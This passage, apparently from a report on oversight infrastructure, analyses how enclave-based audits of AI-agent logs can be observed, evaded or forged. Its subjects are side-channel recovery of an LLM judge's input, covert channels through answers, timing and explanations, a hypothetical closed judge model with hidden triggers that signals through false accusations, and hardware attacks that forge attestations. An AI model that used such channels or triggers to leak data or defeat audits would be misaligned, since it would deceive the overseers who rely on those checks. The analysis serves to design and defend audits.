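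The gateway would also need protection against copying. If the company started a second gateway from the same image with the same credentials, both would have the correct measurement, and the company could show the auditor the records of only one. To prevent this, the auditor could register each permitted gateway's public key, and the tool providers could refuse calls without a signature from a registered gateway.

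## What the host can observe while a query runs

The host cannot read an enclave's memory, but it still manages that memory, schedules the processor and serves the disk. It can therefore track which parts of memory a query touches, in what order and for how long. If the program does more work for some records than for others, the host can use these traces to see where the extra work occurs. Such side-channel attacks leave the encryption and attestation intact, so the auditor still receives a genuine attestation quote and a correct result, and cannot detect the observation from either.

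### What each kind of host could learn

A cloud company that hosts the enclave could learn what is in the logs. A log holder that hosts the enclave already knows what the logs contain, but could learn what the auditor is looking for.

In the January audit, both sides read the query beforehand. The log holder could run it on its own copy of the log, so it gains little by watching the enclave. It gains much more when the query is secret. For example, if the enclave spends extra time on the 2,000 sessions that mention one supplier, the log holder can infer that the auditor is interested in that supplier and prepare for the next audit.

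The host can also interpret a trace by comparing it with traces from its own runs of the program. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025), a study of leaks from AMD SEV-SNP machines, assumes that an attacker first runs the same program on its own hardware with data of its choice to learn which trace belongs to which input. The reproducible builds that let both sides check the image make this easier. A log holder can even use the real log, running queries it suspects the auditor of using and comparing their traces with the one from the audit.

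In Rowstron's design, the log holder serves the files itself, so it can see which ones the enclave requests without using any of these techniques. To hide the auditor's question from the log holder, the enclave would first have to load all the files.

### Following a program page by page

The host keeps the table the processor uses to find each page of memory (usually 4,096 bytes). To track which pages a program uses, the host marks pages as missing. When the program tries to use one, the processor interrupts it and reports the page number to the host, an event called a page fault. The host records the number, marks the page as present and lets the program continue.

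In *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (2015), Xu, Cui and Peinado showed that a list of page numbers can reveal which function an application is running. They attacked Haven and InkTag, two prototypes that shield an application from its operating system, before SGX processors were available. One page can hold many functions, but a sequence of two or three pages was usually enough to identify the function they wanted to track.

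*Controlled-Channel Attacks* used page faults to recover the text of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* (39,719 words) from two programs. The page faults of FreeType, which draws letters, revealed the whole file without an error in each of ten runs. Hunspell, a spell checker, looks up every word in a dictionary that spans many pages. On Haven, its page faults identified 64% of the words exactly, and 89% after a statistical model of English had chosen between words with the same page pattern. The same method applied to a JPEG decoder produced image outlines that were recognisable in most cases.

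Each attack needed only a single run. Earlier side-channel attacks usually had to average over many runs, which limited them to targets that a program uses repeatedly, such as cryptographic keys. Even a query that runs once a month would therefore give the host enough data for an attack.

Confidential virtual machines have the same weakness. On SEV-SNP, the host can withdraw a page directly. On TDX, the host has to call Intel's software module to block the page, but the enclave still stops when it next tries to access it.

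### Single steps, ciphertexts and counters

A host can get finer detail by watching the processor's cache, which stores data in 64-byte lines. It can also set a timer so short that the enclave completes only one instruction between interruptions. *SEV-Step* (2023) showed that this single-stepping works reliably on SEV-SNP. Its two case studies were a cache attack on Linux disk encryption and a way to tell instructions apart by how long they take.

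Such close observation slows a program down. One of Zhang and colleagues' test programs normally ran for 0.46 milliseconds, but it took 0.56 seconds when they recorded its page faults and 8.67 seconds when they also single-stepped it. With both, an audit that normally takes an hour would take more than two years, so a host would have to limit single-stepping to short stretches of code. Intel's TDX also has countermeasures against single-stepping, which are meant to ensure that the enclave makes enough progress between interruptions. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2024 attack called TDXdown exploits gaps in these countermeasures.

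On SEV-SNP, the host can also read the encrypted memory but cannot decrypt it. The processor encrypts each 16-byte block according to its content and address, so the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Suppose the January program keeps its answer in memory as a 0, writes it back after every session and changes it to 1 at the first match. The ciphertext at that address stays the same until the first forbidden session and then changes, so the host learns both the answer and the position of that session. If the program counted matches instead, the ciphertext would change 12 times and reveal all 12 positions.

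The host can also read performance counters, registers in which the processor counts events such as branches and cache misses, normally to help programmers find slow code. *CounterSEVeillance* found 228 kinds of event that a host can count while a SEV-SNP machine runs, even on fully patched systems. By combining the counters with single-stepping, a host can learn which way a program branches and some properties of the values it processes.

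### Lookups, statistics and hostile queries

Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of software that companies use to protect user data. The first was a lookup service from Google's Project Oak, designed to return a table entry without the operator learning which one. With a table of 1,000 entries, the memory pages and cache lines accessed differed enough between lookups to tell them apart. Rowstron's design would need a search index inside the enclave for a log audit, and that index could leak in the same way.

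The second was a Google program that counts how often web addresses occur in users' reports and adds random noise to the totals. The noise protects only the published totals, not the computation. When a user reported an address that no one else had reported, the program ran a loop one more time. In a simplified version of the program, a classifier trained on the traces always correctly detected whether this had happened. A query that counts an agent's transfers by destination would similarly reveal to the host when a new destination appeared.

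The third test used a malicious query. Some services let outsiders run small programs on protected data but limit what these programs can output. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that leaks data to the host through its memory accesses. For each secret byte, it writes to one of 256 blocks in a page, and the host sees which block's ciphertext changes. This transmitted 497,000 bits per second without errors. At that rate, leaking a January session of 40,000 characters would take about 0.6 seconds, even if the output filter allowed only "true" or "false".

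The method works only if whoever writes the query cooperates with the host. If the auditor hosts the machine, the query's writer and the host are the same party, so the log holder cannot safely accept a secret query and should insist on reading it.

### Recovering what a language model reads

An LLM judge reads both the auditor's question and the log text, so a host that reconstructs the model's input obtains both. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on an Intel TDX machine. The attack targets PowerInfer, which can run language models on an ordinary processor. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units called neurons, and PowerInfer saves time by skipping those that the current token does not activate. In the models tested, the weights tracked for each neuron fill more than one memory page, so the host can tell from page faults which neurons were active.

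The attacker needs a copy of the model, which is easy to get if the model is open-weight. The attacker reconstructs the text from left to right. At each position, they run the model on the tokens recovered so far, try possible next tokens from most to least likely, and keep the first one that would activate the observed neurons. Watching 100 neurons in the first layer was enough. On five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the recovered prompts and responses scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original text in which 1 is a perfect match. The monitoring slowed the models by only 3.7 to 7.2%, so a user might not notice it.

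A model that uses all its neurons for every token does not leak in this way, and the attack also fails if a model runs entirely on a GPU. But a program on the CPU normally still prepares the text. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes an attack on the table in which a model looks up each token. By watching the cache, another process on the same computer can learn which rows the model reads, even if a GPU does the rest of the work. The attack was on models outside enclaves, but a malicious host has more control over the cache than an ordinary process. Jo and colleagues also mention TDXRay, which watches confidential virtual machines even earlier, when the software splits text into tokens.

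The CPU and GPU encrypt the traffic between them, but it crosses an interface that the host controls (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025), so the host can still see when data crosses and roughly how much. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 GPU leaves its memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted, while its successor, the B100, encrypts both.

### Treating every record alike

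The most direct defence is to have the program do the same work whatever the data contains. In the January audit, a full scan reads 1,000,000 records whether the answer is "true" or "false". The program must not stop at the first match, because the stopping point would show the host where the match was.

The work on each record must also be the same. Ordinary code branches: it looks for an approval only if a tool call sent data to an unlisted server, and the host sees the extra step. Branch-free code evaluates every condition for every tool call:

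found = found OR (sent AND NOT listed AND NOT approved)

Each term is 0 or 1, and the program writes "found" back every time. To compute "listed", it compares the destination with every entry in the approved list, even after it finds a match. On SEV-SNP, it should also combine "found" with a fresh random number before each write, so that the ciphertext changes even when the value doesn't.

Some queries have to bring records together, for instance to match tool calls with approvals that the company stores in a separate file. Sorting both by session number would do this, but an ordinary sorting program moves records according to what it finds in them. An oblivious sort compares fixed pairs of positions in a fixed order and rewrites both records whether or not it swaps them. A common method, the bitonic sort, needs this many comparisons for n records:

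n × log₂ n × (log₂ n + 1) / 4

Sorting 1,048,576 records this way, the next power of two above a million, takes about 110 million comparisons, while an ordinary sort needs roughly 20 million. The database systems Opaque and ObliDB have oblivious operations built in, so an auditor can write an ordinary database query instead of designing oblivious code. The amount of extra computation depends on the query, since a simple count needs only a scan, whereas matching two tables may need several sorts.

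A program can pad a list of matches with dummies to a fixed length so that the host cannot count the real ones. Zhang and colleagues instead added a random number of dummies to the address-counting program, about 200 on average at a strict privacy setting, which takes much less computation than padding to the maximum. This hid how many times the loop ran, but an earlier part of the program still leaked information through the memory pages it used.

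### Looking up single records

A full scan is wasteful if the judge wants to open only a few sessions. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides which record a program reads by moving records around after every access. In a widely used version, Path ORAM, the enclave stores the sessions as encrypted blocks in a tree of small containers called buckets. It assigns each session to a random leaf and keeps the session somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf. A lookup has three steps:

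1. The enclave finds the session's leaf in a private list and reads every bucket on the path.
2. It assigns the session to a new random leaf.
3. It encrypts the path again and writes it back.

The host sees the enclave read and write one random path through the tree, and a second lookup of the same session usually takes a different path. For a million sessions, the tree has about 20 levels, so with four blocks per bucket, each lookup reads about 80 blocks and writes about 80 back. The private list also needs protection, which adds overhead.

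The saving therefore depends on the number of lookups. After 6,250 lookups, Path ORAM has moved a million blocks, as many as a full scan reads. If ordinary code selects 1% of the January sessions for the judge, reading those 10,000 sessions through ORAM moves 1.6 million blocks, so a scan would be better.

ORAM also doesn't hide the number of lookups. If a judge opens 3 files for one question and 40 for another, the host learns something about both questions. The judge could always make 50 requests, the example limit in Rowstron's design, and make the unneeded ones dummies. That would move 8,000 blocks per question, still far fewer than a scan would.

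Zhang and colleagues tested a full scan and the ORAM that the messaging service Signal developed. A classifier had to decide from a trace whether a series of ten lookups had ended with the first entry of a 1,000-entry table or the last. Guessing would be right half the time. The table converts their scores into the share of correct answers:

| Defence | Host sees pages only | Host also sees ciphertext changes |
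|---|---|---|
| Full scan in constant time | about 52% | 90% |
| Signal's ORAM | about 52% | 66% |

Both defences worked against page faults but failed against the ciphertext channel. Signal designed its ORAM for Intel SGX, which does not have this leak in the same form. The result therefore shows that code written for one vendor's enclaves can leak on another's, but not that Signal's own service is vulnerable. The parties to an audit should test the query on the type of machine they will use.

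### Why an LLM judge is harder to protect

A language model takes longer to run when the session or its answer is longer. It writes the answer one token at a time, with a separate round of computation for each token, so a host that counts the rounds knows the answer's length. If the judge writes a long justification when it finds a violation and a short one when it does not, the host can infer the verdict from the length.

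Some ways of making models faster add to the problem. Besides skipping inactive neurons, Jo and colleagues name mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their parts, chosen according to the token. Switching such features off slows the model, and a mixture-of-experts model cannot work without selecting parts this way.

Fixed lengths would help, but padding every January session from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens would raise the cost of running the judge almost tenfold, and sessions longer than that would still stand out. Having the judge always write 200 tokens is much cheaper and hides the length of the verdict.

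Selecting sessions with ordinary code may also let the host see which ones go to the judge. One compromise is to add nine randomly chosen sessions for every selected one. If the code selects 1% of the January log, the judge then reads 100,000 sessions for about $1,270, and the host knows only that each has a one-in-ten chance of having been selected by the code. If the log holder is the host and has agreed to the selection rule, it can work out the selection anyway, so the extra sessions are unnecessary.

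Even with these measures, the model's computation could leak information. Rowstron leaves full protection for a model inside the enclave to future work on constant-time language models, or on ORAM for the model's weights and intermediate values. Using ORAM for every access to the weights would add far more overhead than using it for log records, because the model reads a large part of its weights for each token it generates.

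### What the vendors leave to software authors

Intel, AMD and Arm exclude page and cache leaks from the threats their confidential virtual machines are meant to stop. In its bulletin *SNPeek* (2026), AMD responds to the study of the same name and classes all the study's techniques as known and outside the scope of SEV-SNP. AMD recommends using constant-time algorithms and avoiding memory accesses that depend on secrets.

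Hardware can close some of the other channels. AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide ciphertext from the host and restrict the host's use of performance counters. When Zhang and colleagues wrote, KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, supported neither feature, so a new processor alone did not guarantee protection.

| What the host observes | Finest detail | Who has to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Page accesses | 4,096 bytes | Software authors, on AMD, Intel and Arm |
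| Cache use | 64 bytes | Software authors, on AMD, Intel and Arm |
| Changes in encrypted memory | 16 bytes | AMD from Zen 5, software authors on older AMD chips; Intel and Arm stop the host from reading this memory |
| Performance counters on AMD | One instruction | AMD from Zen 5, software authors on older chips |

AMD's advice is practical for a short encryption routine, whose author knows which value is secret. An audit image also contains an operating system, a program that parses the log and perhaps a language model, and hardly any of this was designed to hide its memory accesses. Zhang and colleagues consider rewriting general software in constant time impractical and propose measuring each application's leaks instead. For a log audit, the two sides could run the finished image on invented sessions before the first real audit and see whether a classifier can pick out the sessions matching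 the query.

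## What the released results give away

Hiding a query's execution from the host does not help the log holder if the answers reveal too much. An auditor may secretly work for a competitor, or a competitor may have broken into the auditor's computers, and the queries may then have little to do with compliance. The output channel is everything the receiver can learn from a result, including the answer, its length, its arrival time and any error message.

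### Searching for a secret with yes-or-no questions

Suppose a hostile auditor wants to know which customer one January session was about, and the company's customer numbers run from 1 to 1,000,000. The auditor asks whether the number is above 500,000. If the answer is "true", the auditor asks about 750,000, and if not, about 250,000. Each answer halves the range, so 20 questions identify the customer. A password of eight random lowercase letters takes 38 questions, and a 256-bit cryptographic key takes 256, one for each bit.

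The log holder can limit the number of questions. If each answer comes from a set A with |A| members, then K answers can form |A|^K different sequences. The auditor cannot tell apart more secrets than there are sequences, even if it chooses each question in the light of the earlier answers. Measured in bits, the most it can learn is:

leakage ≤ log₂(|A|^K) = K × log₂|A|

Rowstron applies this bound to his own design. With 40 questions and four possible answers to each, a session leaks at most 40 × 2 = 80 bits. He concludes that an auditor could not reconstruct a 256-bit key or a model's weights. This is right for a single session, since at least 176 bits of the key would still be unknown, far too many to guess.

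An honest audit usually reveals much less than the bound. If the auditor was already 99% sure of an answer, the answer conveys only about 0.08 bits on average. But the log holder has to plan for the maximum, because a hostile auditor will choose questions whose answers it cannot predict. The number of bits is also a poor measure of harm, since a single "true" can give away a trade secret.

Honest audits also need a fairly generous limit on questions. In Rowstron's tests with the correct papers, auditing a repository took 38 questions on average and 54 at most. A limit of 40 would have cut off seven of the 21 audits. Raising it to 54 would have let them all finish, but the answers could then reveal up to 108 bits, more than enough to find the customer and the password.

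### Adding up sessions and auditors

The bound applies to one session, and the leaks from several sessions add up. Three sessions could reveal 240 of the key's 256 bits, leaving 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can try quickly. If five auditors each hold one session a month and share their answers, they could learn up to 4,800 bits a year.

The enclave in Rowstron's design cannot enforce a yearly limit, because it keeps no memory between sessions. He chose this so that an attack in one session could not affect the next. The log holder signs a new ticket for every session, so it can track the yearly total itself. If the auditor could start sessions alone, the enclave would have to store the total and protect it against rollback.

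A budget should cover everyone who might exchange results, which for published findings means the public. The Illinois act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish summaries of their audits from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Competitors will be able to read these summaries and combine them across years.

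A log holder could also misuse the budget by setting it so low that no audit can succeed. The contract should therefore fix the number of questions in advance and allow more after an adverse finding.

### Time, errors and wording

The 80-bit bound covers only the answers, not when they arrive. If a reply can take up to 20 minutes and the auditor records its arrival to the second, there are 1,200 possible arrival times. The arrival time can therefore carry log₂ 1,200 ≈ 10.2 bits, about five times the 2 bits carried by a choice among four answers. Together they could carry 12.2 bits per question, so a hostile auditor might need only 21 questions to extract the 256-bit key.

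A secret query written as ordinary code could do this easily by reading ten bits of the key as a number between 0 and 1,023 and waiting that many seconds before replying. An LLM judge is harder to control precisely, but a question could include an instruction to read many more files if a certain name appears. Rowstron notes that variable network delays obscure the timing when the judge calls an outside model. Such delays would hide differences of a second or two, but not of several minutes.

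The remedy is to send every reply after the same delay. Rowstron suggests 20 minutes as an example but did not implement this. At 38 questions, an audit would then take almost 13 hours instead of the 56 minutes he measured on average, but that is acceptable for a monthly audit. A fixed query like the January one needs only one reply, so the enclave could release it at nine the next morning. If the query has not finished by then, the enclave should reply "error".

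Errors can also leak information, because a hostile query can be written to crash when it finds a certain value. If the auditor can continue after a question that gets no reply, each question has five possible outcomes instead of four, and the bound for 40 questions rises from 80 to about 93 bits. An error message that quotes the unreadable record would disclose its contents directly.

One proposal is to allow only two outputs, "no violation found" and "something is wrong", with the second covering violations, crashes and missing data. This lowers the bound to 40 bits. It also removes a log holder's incentive to cause an error to avoid a finding. But an ordinary software fault then looks like a violation.

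Free text can carry far more information. A judge's 200-token explanation, with each token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, could in theory carry about 3,300 bits. A person who reads the explanation before its release might not notice a hidden message, because a text with 20 places where either of two words would do can conceal 20 bits and still read normally.

Ordinary code has to enforce the permitted answers, because a hostile question might cause a model to ignore an instruction. Rowstron's filter compares each reply with the four allowed words and always releases them in lower case. Otherwise, the 16 possible capitalisations of "true" could carry four more bits of information.

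| What the auditor receives | Most it can carry | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| One of four answers | 2 bits | Allow two answers |
| Arrival time to the second, within 20 minutes | 10.2 bits | Reply at a fixed time |
| An exact count up to 1,000,000 | 20 bits | Report one of four ranges |
| An explanation of 200 tokens | about 3,300 bits | Choose from a few fixed sentences |

### Counts and small groups

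Counts need further protection because they can describe very few people. The sample plan in the auditor-in-a-box design withholds counts for groups smaller than three, but an auditor can get around such a minimum by requesting counts for two large groups that differ by one customer. For example, if 212 customers complained about an agent, and the count is 211 with one named customer left out, the auditor learns that this customer complained.

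The parties can prevent this by fixing the groups in advance, for example by country and month, and refusing all others. Adding random noise to each count also hides any one person's contribution, as long as the parties limit the total number of counts.

### Confining a query that the log holder cannot read

A log holder that reads the query beforehand can reject most of these tricks. But the auditor may have good reasons for secrecy, so the parties may want to split the query into an open part and a secret part. Tinfoil (2026) describes an arrangement in which both sides agree on the computation but keep their own inputs private. In a log audit, the agreed program could search for names from a list that only the auditor knows. The log holder could then check that the program returns only one bit, without seeing the names on the list.

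Google accepted this kind of secrecy in the August 2026 pilot. MINT Research reports that the Google researchers expect it to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. A log holder that accepts secret queries takes a greater risk than Google did, because the queries read customers' records, whereas the pilot's evaluators were questioning a model.

If the whole query is secret, the log holder can still restrict what it does. Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Ryoan*, built a sandbox for running untrusted programs on secret data in SGX enclaves. The hardware measures the sandbox, and the sandbox checks the signature of the program it loads. A log holder could thus verify the sandbox without seeing the query. The program can use the network and the disk while it starts up, but three rules apply once it receives somebody else's data:

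- It can no longer reach the network or the disk, and its temporary files stay in the enclave's memory.
- The length of its output depends only on the length of its input. The sandbox pads shorter outputs and cuts off longer ones.
- It processes each input once, and the sandbox then erases everything the program has learned from it.

The January audit could run the secret query on each session separately. The query would return one bit per session, and code that both sides have read would combine the million bits into one answer. This would prevent a hostile query from collecting parts of a secret from different sessions, but it would also rule out legitimate queries that need to compare sessions.

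A program's running time can also reveal its input. The safest option is a fixed running time, which Hunt and colleagues left to future work. An option with less overhead is to allow only a few durations; with eight, a program leaks at most three bits per input. Hunt and colleagues warn that a program with access to random numbers can pick a different bit of the input on each run and reveal it through its running time, so the whole input leaks if it is processed often enough. An auditor may well run a query on the January log several times, so the log holder should deny secret queries any source of randomness.

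Ryoan only partly solves the log holder's problem, because Hunt and colleagues designed it for a different situation. In their examples, a customer sends health data to a company's program and receives the result herself. The company gets nothing back, so the output can safely contain anything. In a log audit, the auditor both writes the query and receives the result, so the log holder needs fixed answers and a budget as well as the sandbox. Hunt and colleagues also do not address leaks through memory pages and caches, which a host working with the auditor could observe.

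### How a company can contest a false alarm

These restrictions make a wrong answer harder to correct. If the judge in the January audit reports a violation that did not happen, the auditor cannot look at the session, and the company may not know which session the report refers to. Giving the auditor the logs would show whether the violation happened, but it would defeat the purpose of the audit.

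The auditor-in-a-box design includes an appeal process for this situation. It rests on the assumption that whenever an alarm is false, some evidence exists that would show this. The company has a set period in which to supply the evidence, in one of two forms:

- A small correction to the data, such as fixing a typing error that triggered the alarm. The enclave runs the query again on the corrected data to see whether the alarm disappears.
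- A further question to the model, whose answer explains the alarm. It might establish, for instance, that what looked like the name of a public figure is the name of an internal product.

Both take place inside the enclave under prompts that the two sides have signed, so neither side can use an appeal to extract data or widen the audit. The enclave records rejected queries and all appeals, including failed ones, in an append-only public ledger. For each successful appeal, a model in the enclave adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." A company searching for an excuse that works would leave a series of failures in the ledger, while an honest company should have an occasional success at the first attempt.

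The designers think this can resolve basically any dispute. They also argue that because a company can clear up false alarms, the judge can be more sensitive, which means the auditor misses fewer violations. So far this is only an argument, because nobody with a real interest in defeating the prototype has tried.

### Innocent and guilty companies on appeal

The process works well for an innocent company whose evidence is in writing. If a manager approved a transfer in a chat that the judge overlooked, the company can ask the model whether that chat contains an approval. But if the manager gave permission by telephone, the enclave may have nothing to examine.

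The company also has to know which session caused the alarm. The enclave could send it an encrypted explanation, like the private proof in Rowstron's design. But a guilty company would also learn from it which passage it has to explain away.

The number of appeals can also be a problem. When the enclave releases one answer for the whole month, the company has to clear every false alarm, perhaps 1,000 in January, before the answer changes from "true" to "false". A more sensitive judge would produce more false alarms to clear.

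A guilty company can more easily hide a violation by claiming to correct the data. Suppose an agent sent data to a forbidden address that differs by one letter from an approved one. The company can call the address a typing error and change the letter. The ledger will then contain the entry "Corrected a misspelled address", just as it would for a real error. The second run shows only that the altered record no longer triggers the query, and changing the right detail would produce that result for almost any violation. A correction should therefore count only if independent evidence supports it, such as a network record of the address the agent contacted.

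The ledger also misses failed attempts made outside the enclave. A guilty company can try hundreds of explanations on its own copy of the open-weight model and submit only the one that works. The public would see a single successful appeal. Even if the enclave picks the model at random, the company can test its explanation on every candidate model first.

A reviewer whom both sides trust could read a random sample of the sessions behind successful appeals, seeing a handful of sessions instead of a million. If the company had to give false explanations for all 12 forbidden sessions and the reviewer read one appeal in ten, the chance of catching at least one false explanation would be about 72%, assuming the reviewer recognises it.

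The ledger also releases information. Five words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 could carry about 66 bits per appeal, almost as much as a session of Rowstron's four-way answers. Replacing them with a choice from a fixed list of 16 reasons would reduce this to four bits. The result of each appeal should also count towards the budget.

Appeals correct only mistakes that harm the company. If the judge misses a violation, the answer is "false" and nobody has a reason to appeal. For missed violations, the auditor still has to rely on the labelled test sessions.

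### A closed model that signals through its verdicts

In a published comment on the auditor-in-a-box design, a reader suggested using a model with secret weights so that the log holder could not practise on a copy. The reader also warned that such a model could have hidden instructions to look for something unrelated to the audit, such as whether an AI company uses a certain training technique. If it found the technique, it would accuse the company of an offence. The company would win its appeal, but whoever planted the instructions would already know that it uses the technique.

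The reader thought the risk might be acceptable, because each verdict can leak only a few bits. As a further safeguard, five companies from five countries could each supply a model, and the enclave would release the majority verdict. Three of the five would then have to collude to pass on hidden information.

The majority rule protects well in clear cases but less well in borderline ones. If the four honest models split two against two, a single dishonest model decides the verdict. When each honest model is equally likely to vote either way, such a split happens 37.5% of the time. When each has a 1% chance of voting wrongly, it happens about 0.06% of the time. A hostile supplier would therefore benefit from vague questions, which the log holder can refuse when it reviews the query.

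The designers prefer a model that both sides can inspect. Inspection helps, but nobody can yet rule out that a model reacts to a secret trigger, even with open weights.

The enclave could release only the final result, at a fixed time after the appeal period ends, and keep the ledger private until then. This would keep a false accusation from conveying information before the appeal is over. But the company would learn of an adverse verdict before the auditor did and could switch the machine off before the release, so a missing result would have to count as adverse.

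## Software attacks that broke enclave isolation

Limits on what an enclave releases help only if the host cannot access what is inside it. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly broken this isolation on Intel and AMD processors using software alone. Most of these attacks require administrative control of the machine, which a log holder already has if it runs the audit in its own data centre.

### Exposed logs and forged verdicts

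Some attacks let the host read an enclave's memory, and others let it change the enclave's computation or the contents of its attestation quote. Reading memory exposes the logs if someone other than the log holder hosts the machine. In the January audit, the log holder is the host, so it already has the logs and gains far more from changing a query's answer from "true" to "false".

An attack that only reads memory can still let the host forge a verdict, because the enclave keeps its signing key sk in memory. A host that copies sk during the audit can sign "false" itself, and the genuine quote attests to that key. Having the hardware sign the result directly would not prevent this on SEV-SNP, because the enclave encrypts its requests for attestation reports with keys that are also in its memory. A host that reads those keys can request a genuine report containing a result of its choice.

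The theft of sk affects only one run, but theft of the processor's attestation key is much worse because it lets the host forge quotes at will.

### Intel SGX and TDX

Foreshadow, an attack on SGX published in August 2018, let a host that controlled the operating system read enclave data from the processor's cache, including data from the enclave that Intel supplies to sign quotes. The researchers extracted the attestation key and could sign a quote for any program. SGX quotes were anonymous at the time, so a verifier could tell that a genuine Intel chip had signed a quote but not which one. An attacker with one stolen key could therefore impersonate any machine until somebody noticed and revoked the key.

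ÆPIC Leak (2022) also exposed attestation keys within seconds. The processor left old data in certain registers, where an administrator could read it without the statistical analysis that side-channel attacks need.

Plundervolt (2019) used a software control to lower the processor's voltage until it made arithmetic errors inside the enclave, then recovered cryptographic keys from the wrong results. Downfall (2023) required the least access, since an ordinary program on the same processor core could read data from an enclave. Intel's fix slowed some programs by up to half.

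In February 2026, Google and Intel published a joint review of TDX that found five vulnerabilities. The most serious, publicly listed as CVE-2025-30513, concerned live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another computer. The host could use the flaw to put an enclave into debug mode and read all its memory, even after the auditor had checked the quote. Intel has fixed the flaw. The quote also shows whether a machine allows migration, so an auditor can reject machines that do. A query that runs for a few hours doesn't need migration.

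### Changing the computation on AMD machines

CacheWarp (2023, CVE-2023-20592) lets the host of a SEV-SNP machine undo some of the enclave's recent writes to memory. An attacker can use this to break into the virtual machine and take over programs in it (The Hacker News, 2026). In principle, the host could also undo the write that records the January program's first match, and the unmodified program would then sign "false".

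*StackWarp* (2026), by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, works on every AMD processor generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and has a similar effect through another part of the processor. It can recover a 2,048-bit RSA key from a single faulty signature. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025, before the researchers published the attack in January 2026.

Microcode is the low-level code that determines how a processor carries out its instructions. AMD signs each update, but Google's researchers found a weakness in the signature check (CVE-2024-56161) that let an administrator load their own microcode. A host could then change what the instructions do while the agreed query runs. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* (2025), Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD fixed it on 17 December, and it became public on 3 February 2025. The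 article lists affected server processors up to the EPYC 9004 series. AMD also lists the newer 9005 series, with a firmware package planned for April 2025.

A host can sometimes change an enclave's behaviour through data that the launch measurement omits. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites a 2025 attack of this kind, BadAML. The host supplies tables that describe the machine's hardware, and the guest's operating system runs small programs contained in them. The launch measurement does not cover these tables, so a malicious host can use them to run its own code in the guest's kernel. Both sides of a log audit would therefore have to check the image's source code and which host-supplied data the image accepts.

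### Fabricked

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that lets a malicious host read an enclave's memory and forge its attestation. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the UEFI, the firmware that prepares the machine before the operating system starts. AMD's security model treats both as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand such an attacker.

SEV-SNP relies on a small separate processor on the chip, the secure processor, to create enclaves and sign their attestation reports. When the machine starts SEV-SNP, the secure processor also fills in a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The hardware uses this table to keep the host out of the enclaves' pages. The parts of the chip exchange data over an internal network called the Infinity Fabric, and the UEFI configures some of its routing. The researchers changed the routing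 so that the secure processor's entries never reached the table. The secure processor did not detect this, and the table kept the contents the host had put there.

The researchers tested two uses of this on an EPYC 9135, a processor from AMD's Zen 5 generation:

- Reading and changing memory. The host switches on debug mode after the enclave has passed attestation. In 1,006 trials, this took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, and the enclave could not detect the failed attempts.
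- Forging attestation. The host starts a modified image, and the secure processor signs a report with the measurement of the original one. This worked every time.

In the January audit, the log holder could use the second attack to run an image that always answers "false" while the report shows the agreed measurement M. The image would generate its own key pair and include the auditor's nonce, so the quote would be fresh. The certificates and signature would also be valid, because Fabricked makes genuine hardware sign a false statement and doesn't need to steal the attestation key.

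The auditor still has to check whether the firmware version has a known flaw. ETH Zurich reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) made it public on 14 April 2026. The enclave signed the January result on 2 February, 71 days before that. AMD dates its fixes for the main server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025, but the machine's manufacturer still had to include them in a BIOS update, and the log holder had to install it. The auditor could not have known in February that this update mattered.

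The advisory understates the problem in two places. Its description mentions "some Zen 5-based products", but its table also lists fixes for the older EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004 series. The table is the better guide to which products are affected, because the researchers had no suitable motherboard for testing those older generations. AMD also rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10, a score that counts harm to integrity but none to confidentiality, even though the host can read everything in the enclave when debug mode is on.

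Schlüter and colleagues identify two causes. The secure processor's firmware did not check that the routing settings were locked, and the chip applied the wrong set of routing rules to the secure processor's memory accesses. They could not determine whether fixing the second cause would require new hardware. AMD's advisory describes only the missing lock check.

### Related attacks since April 2026

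The ETH Zurich group has published three more attacks that misuse the Infinity Fabric. It calls the family XCA, for interconnect corruption attacks.

XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) describes how a hypervisor can get the secure processor to change protected settings elsewhere on the chip. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) makes the secure processor use outdated data from memory while the other cores read newer values. Both attacks can falsify an enclave's attestation data and switch on its debug mode. The researchers report a 100% success rate for each and confirmed both on Zen 4 and Zen 5. Unlike Fabricked, neither requires control of the UEFI.

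XCA's *Mior* (2026) redirects the secure processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The processor's start-up checks pass, but important memory protections remain unset. The host can then read and change the enclave's memory and forge attestation reports, as with Fabricked.

A separate attack, *SKYFALL* (CVE-2026-40671), recovers data that a confidential virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. It builds on earlier attacks and exploits gaps in AMD's defences against them. The attack exposes data but does not directly change it, so a host would need to find a key such as sk to forge a verdict.

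The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reported on Mior and Skyfall on 13 November 2026, the week they became public. AMD lists secure-processor firmware to mitigate Mior and microcode to mitigate Skyfall, both dated 12 August. AMD planned to give server makers the complete platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so some machines were probably still unpatched when the attacks became public.

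### The stolen root seed on EPYC 7003

An auditor who learns of a flaw can look up the firmware version in the quote and reject old versions. This works only if an unpatched machine cannot claim to be patched. AMD enforces this by deriving the signing key from the version number. Each chip contains a secret root seed s, and for one layer of firmware with version v, the chip computes:

seed_v = H^(255−v)(s)

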